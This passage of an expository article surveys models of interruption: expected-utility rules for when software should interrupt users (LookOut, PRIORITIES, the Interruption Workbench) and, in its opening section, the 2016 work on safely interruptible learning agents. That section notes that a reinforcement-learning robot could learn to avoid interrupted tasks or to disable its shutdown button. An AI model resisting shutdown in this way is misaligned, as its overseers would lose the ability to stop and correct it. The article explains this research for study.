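# Models of interruption, 1999 to 2017: the cost of interrupting people and the safe interruption of learning agents

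## Two kinds of interruption and the basic ideas behind the models

An interruption is an outside event that breaks off what a person or a machine is doing. A program can interrupt a person, as when a question about installing an update appears on the screen while someone is writing a letter. A person can also interrupt a machine, as when an operator presses the stop button because something is about to go wrong halfway through a robot's job. Between 1999 and 2017, computer scientists built mathematical models of both situations. Both groups of researchers used the word "interruptibility", but with different meanings.

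*Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues, 2003) treats interruptibility as a person's condition at a particular moment. In its example, a colleague who walks past an open office door can usually tell before reaching the next door whether this is a bad time, and can weigh the benefit of going in against the disruption. Computers could not do this. To measure interruptibility, the researchers prompted four office workers at random moments, about twice an hour, to rate their own from one (most interruptible) to five. They deliberately left the importance of the message out of the rating, since a program would have to weigh that separately, so the rating measures only how disruptive an interruption would be at that moment.

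The robot's case comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong of Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which matters more to its owners and earns 1. It rains half the time. When it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, and the robot earns nothing for that trip. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside is worth 1 without interruptions but only 0.5 on average with them. Sorting earns more than that average, so a robot that learns from experience has a reason to stay inside. The owners set the rewards correctly and the operator only wanted to get the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions taught it to stop fetching boxes. A more capable machine could learn to disable the shutdown button, because it loses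 reward whenever someone presses it. Interruptibility in this second sense is a property of how an agent learns. The 2016 definition of safe interruptibility requires, roughly, that an agent still learn what it would have learned if nobody had ever stopped it.

A badly timed question immediately takes up a few minutes of the letter-writer's time and tries their patience. Stopping the robot may do almost no harm that day but make it behave worse weeks later.

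The two groups of researchers seem to have worked largely apart. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper cites work on reinforcement learning, the theory of idealised agents and warnings about machines that resist shutdown, but no studies of interrupted people. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, the 1999 paper by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel on when a program should interrupt its user, draws on psychology, Bayesian statistics and text classification. It cites nothing on reinforcement learning, although Q-learning, the algorithm at the centre of the 2016 paper, was already ten years old. Reference lists can't prove that the two groups never talked, but the groups had little reason to, because they were working on different problems. Horvitz and colleagues had to guess a person's state of mind, while Orseau and Armstrong had to work out how being stopped would affect what an algorithm learned.

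### What psychologists had found before 1999

Psychologists had been interrupting people in experiments since the 1920s. In 1927 Bluma Zeigarnik, working with Kurt Lewin, gave people about twenty small tasks, such as stringing beads or solving puzzles, and interrupted half of them. Her subjects later recalled more of the interrupted tasks than the finished ones. A year later Maria Ovsiankina reported that people returned to interrupted tasks unprompted when they had the chance. Lewin explained both results by proposing that the intention to do a task creates a tension that only completing the task releases.

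Only Ovsiankina's result has held up. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) pooled the studies that used this method. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one, so interrupted tasks had no advantage in recall. Across 21 publications, about 67% of people resumed the interrupted task.

A designer cannot learn from either result how hard it is to resume an interrupted task, and that difficulty is a large part of the harm an interruption does. Gillie and Broadbent (1989), in *What makes interruptions disruptive?*, measured it with a computer adventure game. Players memorised a list of five or seven items and moved from place to place to collect them, such as bread from the baker. Partway through some lists, another task replaced the game on the screen. Simple sums did no measurable harm, whether they lasted thirty seconds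 or two and three-quarter minutes. Memorising and recalling lists of words for two and three-quarter minutes did slow players down, as did about fifty seconds of sums in which letters stood for the digits. After those coded sums, players needed 26.0 seconds per item, compared with 22.4 seconds at the same stage of an uninterrupted list.

Gillie and Broadbent concluded that an interruption's complexity and its similarity to the main task affect how disruptive it is, but that its length does not, at least within the range they tried. The claim about length is weaker. Each experiment had only ten subjects. With the long run of simple sums, players took 21.8 seconds per item on interrupted lists and 19.3 on the others, which Gillie and Broadbent counted as no effect. With the word lists the figures were 21.7 and 18.4, which they counted as disruption. These gaps are not very different, and a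 larger experiment might well have found that long, easy interruptions are disruptive too. The finding about complexity is more useful to a designer, because it means that no single value can represent the harm of every interruption, even for the same person at the same task.

### Expected utility

A program that is about to interrupt someone usually cannot determine what the interruption will cost, because it cannot detect whether the person is concentrating or daydreaming. The standard tool for deciding under this uncertainty is expected utility. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

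Suppose an alert is worth 10 if the user is idle and −20 if the user is concentrating, and the program puts the chance that the user is idle at 70%:

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1$$

Sending nothing is worth 0, so the program should send the alert. If the chance that the person is idle drops to 60%, the sum for the same alert becomes 6 − 8 = −2, and the program should wait.

The arithmetic is simple, but the numbers are hard to get. A modeler has to measure lost seconds, annoyance and a missed appointment on one scale, and estimate a probability from keystrokes and calendar entries. Most of the work on interrupting people went into these two tasks.

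### Reinforcement learning

The robot in the warehouse also tries to maximize expected value, but nobody gives it the probabilities. Instead, it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, which is called reinforcement learning.

At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward* and moves to a new state. The warehouse robot has two states, inside and outside, and its actions include sorting, going out and carrying a box. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. Most theorems about learning algorithms assume this kind of problem.

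A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent looks for the policy that brings the most reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Without discounting the total would be infinite, and so would the total for a reward of 0.9 at every step, which leaves no way to prefer one to the other. A γ close to 1 makes the agent far-sighted, and a γ of 0 makes it care only about the next reward.

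The agent keeps a table of *Q-values*. The entry Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. If the table were accurate, the agent could take the action with the highest entry in each state, which is the *greedy* choice. Early in learning, the table is wrong. A robot that had one bad trip outside and acted greedily from then on might never go out again, and so never learn that its estimate was wrong. The agent therefore needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions that do not look best. A common method, called ε-greedy, is to act at random with a small probability ε and greedily the rest of the time.

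### The Q-learning and Sarsa update rules

That description of a Q-value leaves open how the agent carries on after taking action a. It might choose the best action at every later step, or it might keep behaving as it actually does, including taking random steps. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, differ on this point.

Both update one entry of the table after each step by mixing the old estimate with a new one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new estimate gets. Orseau and Armstrong give the rules as follows, in lightly simplified notation.

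Q-learning:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')\right]$$

Sarsa:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

In both rules the square bracket holds the new estimate: the reward the agent has just received, plus the discounted value of the state it has reached. Q-learning values that state by the best action available there, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa uses $a_{t+1}$, the action the agent really takes next. (The name spells out what the rule needs: state, action, reward, state, action.)

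Some made-up numbers for the warehouse robot show how much can hang on this. The robot is inside, values going out at 0.9, and goes out, for a reward of 0. Once outside it values carrying a box at 1 and standing still at 0. This time a random exploratory step makes it stand still. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. The two rules revise the value of going out like this:

| Rule | New value of going out |
|---|---|
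| Q-learning | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9 |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.45 |

The wasted step leaves the value of going out unchanged under Q-learning but halves it under Sarsa, because this time the agent stood still after going out.

Q-learning is therefore *off-policy*, because the agent follows a policy that includes random steps but learns the value of the policy that always takes the best action. Sarsa is *on-policy*, because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including the random steps. The agent's behaviour still matters in Q-learning, which corrects an entry only when the agent takes that action in that state. Its estimates become reliable only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

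This can be an advantage for Sarsa, as a well-known textbook exercise shows. An agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. When one step in ten is random, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs right along the edge, and the agent regularly falls off. Sarsa's values include the effect of the random steps, so it learns a longer route away from the edge and earns more reward during learning. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both algorithms end up on the short route, because an agent that no longer takes random steps can safely walk along the edge.

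Stopping a robot is much like making it take a random exploratory step, because either way the robot does something other than what it would have done. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model interruptions as actions imposed on the agent. A designer can phase out exploration, but an operator may need to keep interrupting for as long as the robot works. The interruptions then affect Sarsa's values indefinitely, but they have no lasting effect on Q-learning's values as long as the agent still gets enough chances to try every action. The 2016 proofs depend on this difference.

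## 1999: when a program should interrupt its user

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published two papers that use expected utility to decide when a program should interrupt its user. In one, a program guesses what the user wants to do next and decides whether to step in and help. In the other, written with Andy Jacobs and David Hovel, a program decides whether to announce a new message right away. Unlike the warehouse robot, neither program learns from reward. Both use utilities supplied by people and probabilities from a statistical model.

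### Four outcomes and a threshold

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, considers a user who has just opened an email that may be about a meeting. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can make the next move.) The program could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, but the user may not want that. Horvitz writes G if the user has the goal of scheduling something and ¬G if not, and A if the program acts and ¬A if it does nothing. Each of the four possible outcomes gets a utility between 0 and 1. Here is a made-up set of values:

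| | User wants the calendar (G) | User does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Program opens it (A) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Program does nothing (¬A) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The program estimates p, the probability that the user has the goal, from the text of the message. Acting and doing nothing are equally good when

$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

which rearranges to

$$p\,[u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)] = (1-p)\,[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)]$$

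The bracket on the left is the benefit of helping someone who wants help. The bracket on the right is the harm of helping someone who does not. Horvitz draws the two expected utilities as crossing lines and leaves the algebra to the reader. Solving for p gives the threshold p*, above which the program should act:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}$$

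With the values in the table, the benefit and the harm are both 0.6, so p* = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5.

Four utilities look like a lot to ask of a designer, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. Pauker and Kassirer had worked out the same threshold for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as

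$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

with B for the benefit and H for the harm. A designer who thinks that a needless calendar window does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good can set the threshold at 0.75 without choosing any other number.

The ratio changes with the user's circumstances. A needless window does more harm to someone deep in another task. If that lowers u(A,¬G) from 0.2 to 0, the harm rises to 0.8 and the threshold for acting rises from 0.5 to 0.57. Horvitz also gives two cases that lower the threshold. On a large screen, a needless window does less harm because it covers less of what the user is looking at. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help. If hurry lowers u(¬A,G) from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.43.

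### Asking the user first

The program can also ask. Horvitz adds two utilities for this, u(D,G) and u(D,¬G), where D stands for dialog. Asking someone who wants the calendar is usually a little worse than simply opening it, and asking someone who does not want it is usually better than opening it needlessly. Take u(D,G) = 0.85 and u(D,¬G) = 0.65. The formula for p* then works for each pair of neighbouring options. Between doing nothing and asking, the threshold is

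$$\frac{0.8 - 0.65}{(0.8 - 0.65) + (0.85 - 0.4)} = 0.25$$

and between asking and acting it is

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.2}{(0.65 - 0.2) + (1 - 0.85)} = 0.75$$

So the program does nothing when p is below 0.25, asks when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and acts when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.75, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.6.

These numbers are for a question that always gets a correct answer and lowers the value of the outcome by 0.15 either way. A user who wants the calendar gets it, with a value of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and a user who doesn't want it doesn't get it, with a value of 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. For any question of this kind that lowers the value by c, the two thresholds simplify to c/B and 1 − c/H. They meet when c = BH/(B + H), which is 0.3 here, and a question with a higher c is never worth asking.

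Horvitz works out the effect of concentration only for the choice between acting and doing nothing. Once the program can ask, the effect is less obvious, because a question also interrupts a busy person:

| User's situation | Does nothing below | Acts above |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly occupied | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Concentrating; a needless window does more harm (H = 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Concentrating; a question also costs more (c = 0.24) | 0.40 | 0.70 |

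In the last row, the program stays silent more often than it would for someone lightly occupied. It also acts without asking when it is only fairly sure of the user's goal, where it would ask a less busy user, because interrupting with a question would be worse than risking a mistake.

A doctor has the same three options: treat the patient, hold off or order a test. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that the doctor's two thresholds depend on how often the test gives a wrong result. Horvitz's model has no error rates for questions, so u(D,G) and u(D,¬G) have to account for anything that can go wrong with a question, including a user who is too busy to answer.

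### LookOut

Horvitz's group built these rules into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It made this estimate with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two sets of examples. The group trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

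If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time. It could interpret "tomorrow" in an email from yesterday as today, and it had rules for phrases such as "grab lunch" and "later in the week". It then filled in an appointment for the user to correct. When it could not find a definite time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month.

The fallback of showing a whole week also helps with a weakness of fixed thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic formula assumes the utilities don't change with the probability. A vaguely worded email can break that assumption, because it makes the user's goal harder to guess and LookOut more likely to fill in the wrong appointment. The utility of acting then falls along with p. Showing a whole week is less useful than filling in a correct appointment, but it is much harder to get wrong.

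LookOut could present its question in an ordinary dialog box or through an animated character like those in Microsoft's Office Assistant. The character spoke aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help, and longer still if it heard a "hmm". Users could change LookOut's default utilities, or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting.

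Even welcome help can come too early, while the user is still reading. Horvitz's group therefore recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. An S-shaped curve fitted the data, so the delay grew slowly with length for short messages, faster for medium ones, and then levelled off. The axes of the plot for one user run to 2,500 bytes of text and ten seconds. LookOut used a default curve from these studies to decide how long to wait before offering help. It could also fit a new curve by recording how a particular user worked.

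The equal halves of the training set are a problem for the thresholds. In most inboxes far fewer than half of the messages call for an appointment, and a classifier that has learned from equal numbers will overestimate the probability. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a formula to correct for this. Suppose LookOut's classifier puts a message at 0.8, but only one message in ten in the user's inbox is about scheduling. The correct probability is then

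$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

With the thresholds from the worked example, LookOut would open the calendar at 0.8, although at 0.31 it should only ask. Horvitz mentions no such correction. LookOut did keep collecting examples from the user's own mail, marking a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards. This would gradually have given it a more realistic mix of examples.

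Horvitz reports no accuracy figure for LookOut and no comparison of people working with and without it. He demonstrated LookOut in a 1998 national television commercial, which Microsoft includes on its page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*.

### What an alert costs

LookOut had to guess what the user wanted. A program that announces new email can guess this more easily, since most people want to read their important mail eventually, but it has to decide whether the announcement can wait. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz and colleagues compare the cost of interrupting the user now with the cost of leaving the message unread.

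To work out the cost of an interruption, the program estimates the probability of each of several possible states of attention, such as focused writing, browsing documents, listening to a presentation, casual conversation and travel. The researchers built a Bayesian network by hand to make these estimates. Such a network links variables by conditional probabilities, so observing some of them changes the estimates for the others. The observed variables included the user's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, the application in use, and mouse and keyboard actions.

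Every combination of an alert $A_i$ and a state of attention $F_j$ has its own cost, $C^a(A_i, F_j)$. A box that covers the user's text until they click it away costs more than one that appears at the edge of the screen and fades. The expected cost of alerting (ECA) is the average over the possible states, given the evidence $E^a$ about the user's attention:

$$\text{ECA} = \sum_j C^a(A_i, F_j)\, p(F_j \mid E^a)$$

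Suppose an alert has a cost of 8 if the user is busy and 1 if the user is idle. If the program estimates a 0.7 probability that the user is busy and 0.3 that the user is idle, the expected cost is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9.

### What a delay costs

In its general form, the cost of a delay is the difference between what the user could achieve by acting on the message now and what they could achieve by acting on it later. Someone who reads about a competitive bid too late may lose the deal, and someone who learns late about a meeting has less time to prepare. But nobody can list the possible actions and their outcomes for every email. Horvitz and colleagues instead divide messages into a few classes of urgency, and give each class $H_i$ a constant rate of loss, $C^d(H_i)$. A classifier estimates the probability of each class from evidence $E^d$ in the message, and the average rate is the message's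 expected criticality (EC):

$$\text{EC} = \sum_i C^d(H_i)\, p(H_i \mid E^d)$$

If urgent messages lose 0.6 a minute and ordinary ones 0.02, a message with a 20% chance of being urgent loses 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.136 a minute on average. With a 40% chance it loses 0.252.

A constant rate of loss doesn't suit some messages. An email sent at 11:40 about lunch at noon loses little value in its first ten minutes, but nearly all of it is gone soon after noon. Horvitz and colleagues accept that the rate can vary, and that it usually falls once a meeting has passed, but they use constant rates to keep the calculation simple.

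An alert does not save the user the whole loss, because the user would have looked at the inbox sooner or later anyway. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between these unprompted looks the *inspection interval*, and the program estimates it from the user's activity. The expected value of transmitting an alert (EVTA) is the loss that it prevents between now and the next unprompted look. With constant rates, their formula comes down to

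$$\text{EVTA} = \text{EC} \times (\text{expected time until the user would look anyway})$$

The program has to keep revising that expected time, since someone who last looked fifty minutes ago cannot be partway through a twenty-minute interval. The net expected value of the alert is NEVA = EVTA − ECA, and the program should send the alert when this is positive. If the user would next look in 30 minutes, the two messages come out like this:

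| Chance that the message is urgent | Loss per minute | Value of alerting | Cost of alerting | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.136 | 4.08 | 5.9 | −1.82 | Wait |
| 40% | 0.252 | 7.56 | 5.9 | 1.66 | Alert |

The program sends the more urgent message even though the user is probably busy and a busy user would be slightly better off without it (7.56 is less than 8), because the 30% chance that the user is idle makes up for the possible loss. A program that knew what the user was doing would send both messages to an idle user and neither to a busy one. That would raise the average net value from 1.66 to 0.3 × (7.56 − 1) ≈ 1.97 for the more urgent message, and from 0 to 0.3 × (4.08 − 1) ≈ 0.92 for the other. Better sensing of the user's state is therefore worth about three times as much for the message that the program currently holds back.

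The rule compares alerting now with not alerting at all, so the program can alert too early. Suppose the user will finish a task and be idle in ten minutes, when an alert will cost 1. Sending the more urgent message then would still prevent twenty minutes of loss, for a net value of 20 × 0.252 − 1 = 4.04, compared with 1.66 for sending it now. To allow for this, Horvitz and colleagues suggest another baseline, in which the program holds messages until interrupting costs almost nothing. Against that baseline, an immediate alert avoids a wait of ten minutes instead of thirty. It prevents a loss of 2.52, which is less than the cost of interrupting now, so the program waits.

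The program can also combine several messages in one alert. It adds up their values and subtracts the cost of a single, somewhat more complicated interruption. Two messages worth 4.08 each do not justify separate alerts that cost 5.9 each. Together they are worth 8.16, so a joint alert that costs 6.9 has a net value of 1.26. But adding up the values assumes that the messages are independent, and Horvitz and colleagues warn that messages in a sequence often concern the same thing. If both emails are about the same room change, the user learns little from the second, and the pair may be worth only 5, which is less than the alert costs.

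### PRIORITIES and its evaluation

Horvitz and colleagues put most of their practical work into estimating how urgent an email was, for a family of prototypes called PRIORITIES. The classifier was again a linear support vector machine. Besides ordinary words, it could use clues that the researchers had devised, including whether the sender was a person or a mailing list, the sender's place in the company hierarchy, whether the email went to the user alone, and phrases such as "as soon as possible". It could also use references to the future or the past, because an email about last week's meeting is seldom urgent.

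The researchers trained the classifier on about 1,500 messages, roughly half of them high priority. They tested it on another 500 that a user had picked from a large inbox, 250 as high priority and 250 as low. They plotted how often it mistook high-priority messages for low-priority ones, and the reverse, at different cut-offs, but gave no single accuracy figure. In a further test, one of the researchers scored the urgency of 200 messages from 1 to 100. These messages had arrived over three days. The classifier's expected criticality had a correlation of 0.9 with the scores.

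That is weak evidence for a system meant to interrupt people. The 200 scores came from one person, who had helped to design the system. In the 500-message test, a user had chosen clear members of two groups, or at least messages they felt able to classify, while a real inbox is full of doubtful cases. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, which matters for the alert rule. If every estimate of criticality were ten times too high, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the program would interrupt the user for almost everything.

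None of these tests covered the decision to interrupt, either. Many Microsoft employees tried a version of PRIORITIES that sorted their email by urgency and could play a sound, bring its window to the front or forward urgent messages to a mobile phone. The net-value calculation ran in a separate research version, PRIORITIES-Attend, for which Horvitz and colleagues report no results.

Google later tested a similar classifier on a much larger scale in Gmail's Priority Inbox, which ranks email by how likely the user is to act on it. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, reports about 80% accuracy, judged by what users did with their mail. About 2,000 Google employees with the feature spent 6% less time reading email than colleagues who received similar amounts, and 13% less time reading unimportant email. The paper describes no random assignment, so the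 two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, this is better evidence that a program can usefully sort email by importance than anything in the 1999 paper. Microsoft's page about the paper by Horvitz and colleagues describes PRIORITIES as an ancestor of Outlook's Focused Inbox. However, a program can sort an inbox without deciding when to interrupt its user.

### Do the costs and benefits separate?

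The alert rule takes the benefit of an alert, which depends on the message, and subtracts its cost, which depends on the user's state and the form of the alert. Horvitz and colleagues explicitly assume that the two can be separated this way. Gillie and Broadbent had already given a reason to doubt this when they found that complex interruptions do more harm, which suggests that the cost also depends on the message.

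A year after the alerting paper, Czerwinski, Cutrell and Horvitz (2000), in *Instant Messaging*, tested how a message's content affects the harm it does. Nine experienced Office users searched for particular web pages and then judged whether a hobbyist, an upscale web design firm or a small company's IT department had designed them. During some searches, they had to open an instant message and answer "OK". Half the messages gave the correct category, and the others contained an irrelevant fact about the site. People took longer to deal with the irrelevant messages and longer to return to their search afterwards.

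The study had nine participants, and its relevant messages gave away part of the answer, so the size of the effect means little. But the direction of the effect is a problem for the model. A message about the current task is both more useful now and less disruptive, so relevance changes both the benefit and the cost that the model subtracts from it. A program that treats the cost as fixed will hold back some messages that help with the work in progress. The designer could let the cost depend on the message as well, but would then need a way to recognise relevance to the current task and would have to specify many more costs.

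The inspection interval has a similar weakness. The rule depends on when the user would look at the inbox without alerts, and a program that already sends alerts cannot observe that. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, recorded 20 Microsoft employees for two weeks and had them turn off email alerts for the second week. On average, they switched to Outlook almost as often without alerts (19.3 times an hour) as with them (21.9). But 12 people opened it less often, by an average of 41%, and the other 8 opened it more often, by an average of 131%. An interval estimated while alerts are on could therefore be far too long for one user and far too short for another.

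Those rates also raise doubts about what the model counts as a benefit. Someone who opens Outlook 21.9 times an hour does so about every three minutes, though not always to read email. Even the more urgent message in the example, which loses 0.252 a minute, would lose only about 0.7 in that time, so the rule would almost never interrupt that person. Yet 17 of the 18 people who answered the final survey wanted their alerts back, including some who thought they got more done without them.

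Iqbal and Horvitz attribute this to awareness. Most alerts did not make people switch to their email at once, because they could often see from the sender and subject that they could carry on working. The 1999 model assigns no value to learning that nothing urgent has arrived, or to no longer having to check. For the eight people who opened Outlook more often in the second week, alerts may well have prevented more interruptions than they caused.

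### Where the utilities come from

The worked examples above use invented utilities, but a real program needs someone to supply them, and the number of values grows quickly. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a successor called the Notification Platform, which calculated the net dollar value of each message for every available device and form of alert, and chose the best option. Its model had about 15 states of attention. Two visual forms and three choices of sound make six kinds of desktop alert, so the desktop alone needed about 90 costs. Users could adjust a set of default costs with sliders, and the researchers were still working on better ways to collect preferences.

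LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly instead. Horvitz notes that a threshold set this way still implies utilities. A user who wants the program to act only when it is 90% sure treats a needless action as nine times as harmful as a welcome one is helpful.

Evidence from medicine suggests that people's stated thresholds often don't match their utilities. Basinga and colleagues asked 28 health professionals in Rwanda how likely tuberculosis had to be before they would treat a patient without further tests, and their answers averaged 52.5%. They also asked for the estimates of harm and benefit that go into the formula, which gave a threshold of 2.8%. Under the formula, the stated threshold implies that needless treatment does slightly more harm than needed treatment does good, but the professionals' own estimates made the benefit about 35 times as large as the harm. In a similar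 survey of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the stated threshold was 25% and the calculated ones were between 2% and 6%.

de Rooij and colleagues, who review both surveys, suggest that clinicians feel worse about harm that they cause by treating than about harm that they allow by not treating. Including cost and regret in the Rwandan calculation raised the threshold to 11.9%, which is still far from 52.5%. Computer users may well judge programs in a similar way and resent an unwanted pop-up more than a missed reminder that costs them just as much time. If so, a designer who measures utilities in lost minutes will set the thresholds too low, and users will find the program pushy.

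The Gmail team had hoped to avoid asking users anything. Aberdeen and colleagues found that people disagreed about whether it was worse to miss an important email or to see an unimportant one marked as important. They also could not work out these preferences from behaviour, because many people open email that they find interesting but not important. Their solution was to move a user's threshold whenever that user kept correcting the program in the same direction. On a set of 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, personal models reduced the error rate from 45% to 38%, and personal thresholds reduced it further to 31%. (Users mostly mark messages that the program has got wrong, so all three figures overstate the errors in ordinary use.)

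This method works less well for interruptions. A Gmail user can see every message, including those the program ranked too low, and can correct mistakes in both directions. Someone who gets an unwanted alert can complain, but someone who should have had an alert and did not may never notice, so the corrections would mostly lead the program to send fewer alerts. Horvitz's group had already begun to try a different approach, estimating the cost of an interruption from recordings of people at work.

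## 2000 to 2008: measuring what an interruption costs a person

### The Interruption Workbench

The person who set up the 1999 alert rule also had to supply the costs it used. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid a particular disruption, such as a phone call during focused work. Analysts of medical decisions already used willingness to pay in this way, and Horvitz and Apacible report that their users were comfortable naming prices.

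A program also has to recognise when interrupting the user would have a high cost. Horvitz and Apacible built the Interruption Workbench to learn this from recordings. A camera behind the user's shoulder films the screen and part of the office, while software logs the applications in use, typing and mouse activity, the calendar, sounds of conversation and whether the user is facing the screen. The user later watches the video and marks each point where the cost of interruption changed between low, medium and high. The user also sets a price on each kind of interruption at each level. The Workbench then cuts the recording into two-second slices and learns a Bayesian network that predicts the level from the logged events. The program uses the predicted probabilities and the user's prices to calculate an expected cost in the same way as in 1999.

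Two subjects each recorded five one-hour sessions. The network learned from a random 85% of each subject's slices, and Horvitz and Apacible tested it on the rest:

| Share of slices with the correct level | Subject 1 | Subject 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common level | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Subject's own model | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Subject's own model, computer activity only | 0.64 | 0.60 |
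| The other subject's model | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| One model trained on three people | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Each subject's model, when tested on the other subject, did worse than always guessing the same answer. Pooling data from three people helped, but unevenly. For subject 2, the pooled model slightly outperformed the personal one, although Horvitz and Apacible describe the pooled model as the weaker of the two. For subject 1, the pooled model was barely better than guessing. The pool included each subject's own recordings, so these figures don't measure how well a pooled model would work for a new user.

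The figures for the personal models are probably also too high. Subject 1 changed level only 202 times in 9,384 slices, so a level lasted about a minute and a half on average. With a random split, most test slices lie within seconds of training slices that have the same label and similar screen activity. A network can do well by recognising the stretch of work, without learning anything that would help it the next day. Training on four of the sessions and testing on the fifth would have been a harder and fairer test.

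The accuracies also measure how often the predicted level was right among the three, not how large the errors were in dollars. Suppose a user would pay $4 to avoid a phone call at a high-cost moment, $1 at a medium-cost one and nothing at a low-cost one. Mistaking high for low would then misstate the price by $4, and mistaking medium for low would misstate it by $1, but each counts as one error. Users also only stated what they would pay, and Horvitz and Apacible describe no test in which anyone paid.

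### Predicting people's own ratings with sensors

In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues had four office workers rate their own interruptibility on the spot rather than from video afterwards. The workers gave 672 ratings over 602 hours of recording. To test how well other people could estimate these ratings, the researchers showed 40 observers clips of 15 or 30 seconds and asked them to imagine walking in and guess the worker's rating. On the five-point scale, the observers were right 30.7% of the time, hardly better than the 29.4% they would have scored by always guessing 5, the least interruptible. They did better at telling 5s from all other ratings, getting 76.9% right, compared with 70.6% for always guessing "not 5".

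Compared with the worker's own judgment, the observers overestimated how interruptible the worker was in half of all cases and underestimated it in only 19%. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt may be inclined to think they can.

A statistical model separated the 5s from the rest with 82.4% accuracy, against a baseline of 68.0% for the full set of ratings. Human coders stood in for sensors, noting from the recordings who was talking, sitting, typing or on the phone. Using only whether anyone in the office was talking gave 75.9% accuracy. The 82.4% figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers picked ten features out of almost 500 by adding whichever one most improved accuracy. When they selected features by a method that ignored the model's accuracy, the models did about as well as the observers.

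Fogarty, Hudson and Lai (2004), in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, repeated the work with real sensors: a microphone, switches on the door and telephone, motion detectors and a log of computer activity. Ten employees of a corporate research laboratory gave 975 ratings. The model reached 79.5% against a baseline of 70.1%, and a separate model for the two managers reached 87.7%. But the workers had given a rating of 5 on 292 occasions, and the general model recognised only 135 of them. A program that relied on it would treat more than half of the worst moments as acceptable. (One participant dropped out because the requests for ratings annoyed her.)

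### Immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled interruption

Predicting a good moment is only one way to decide when to interrupt. McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguishes four, using the example of someone who supervises a robotic driver while talking to a passenger:

- *Immediate*: the robot demands attention as soon as it needs it.
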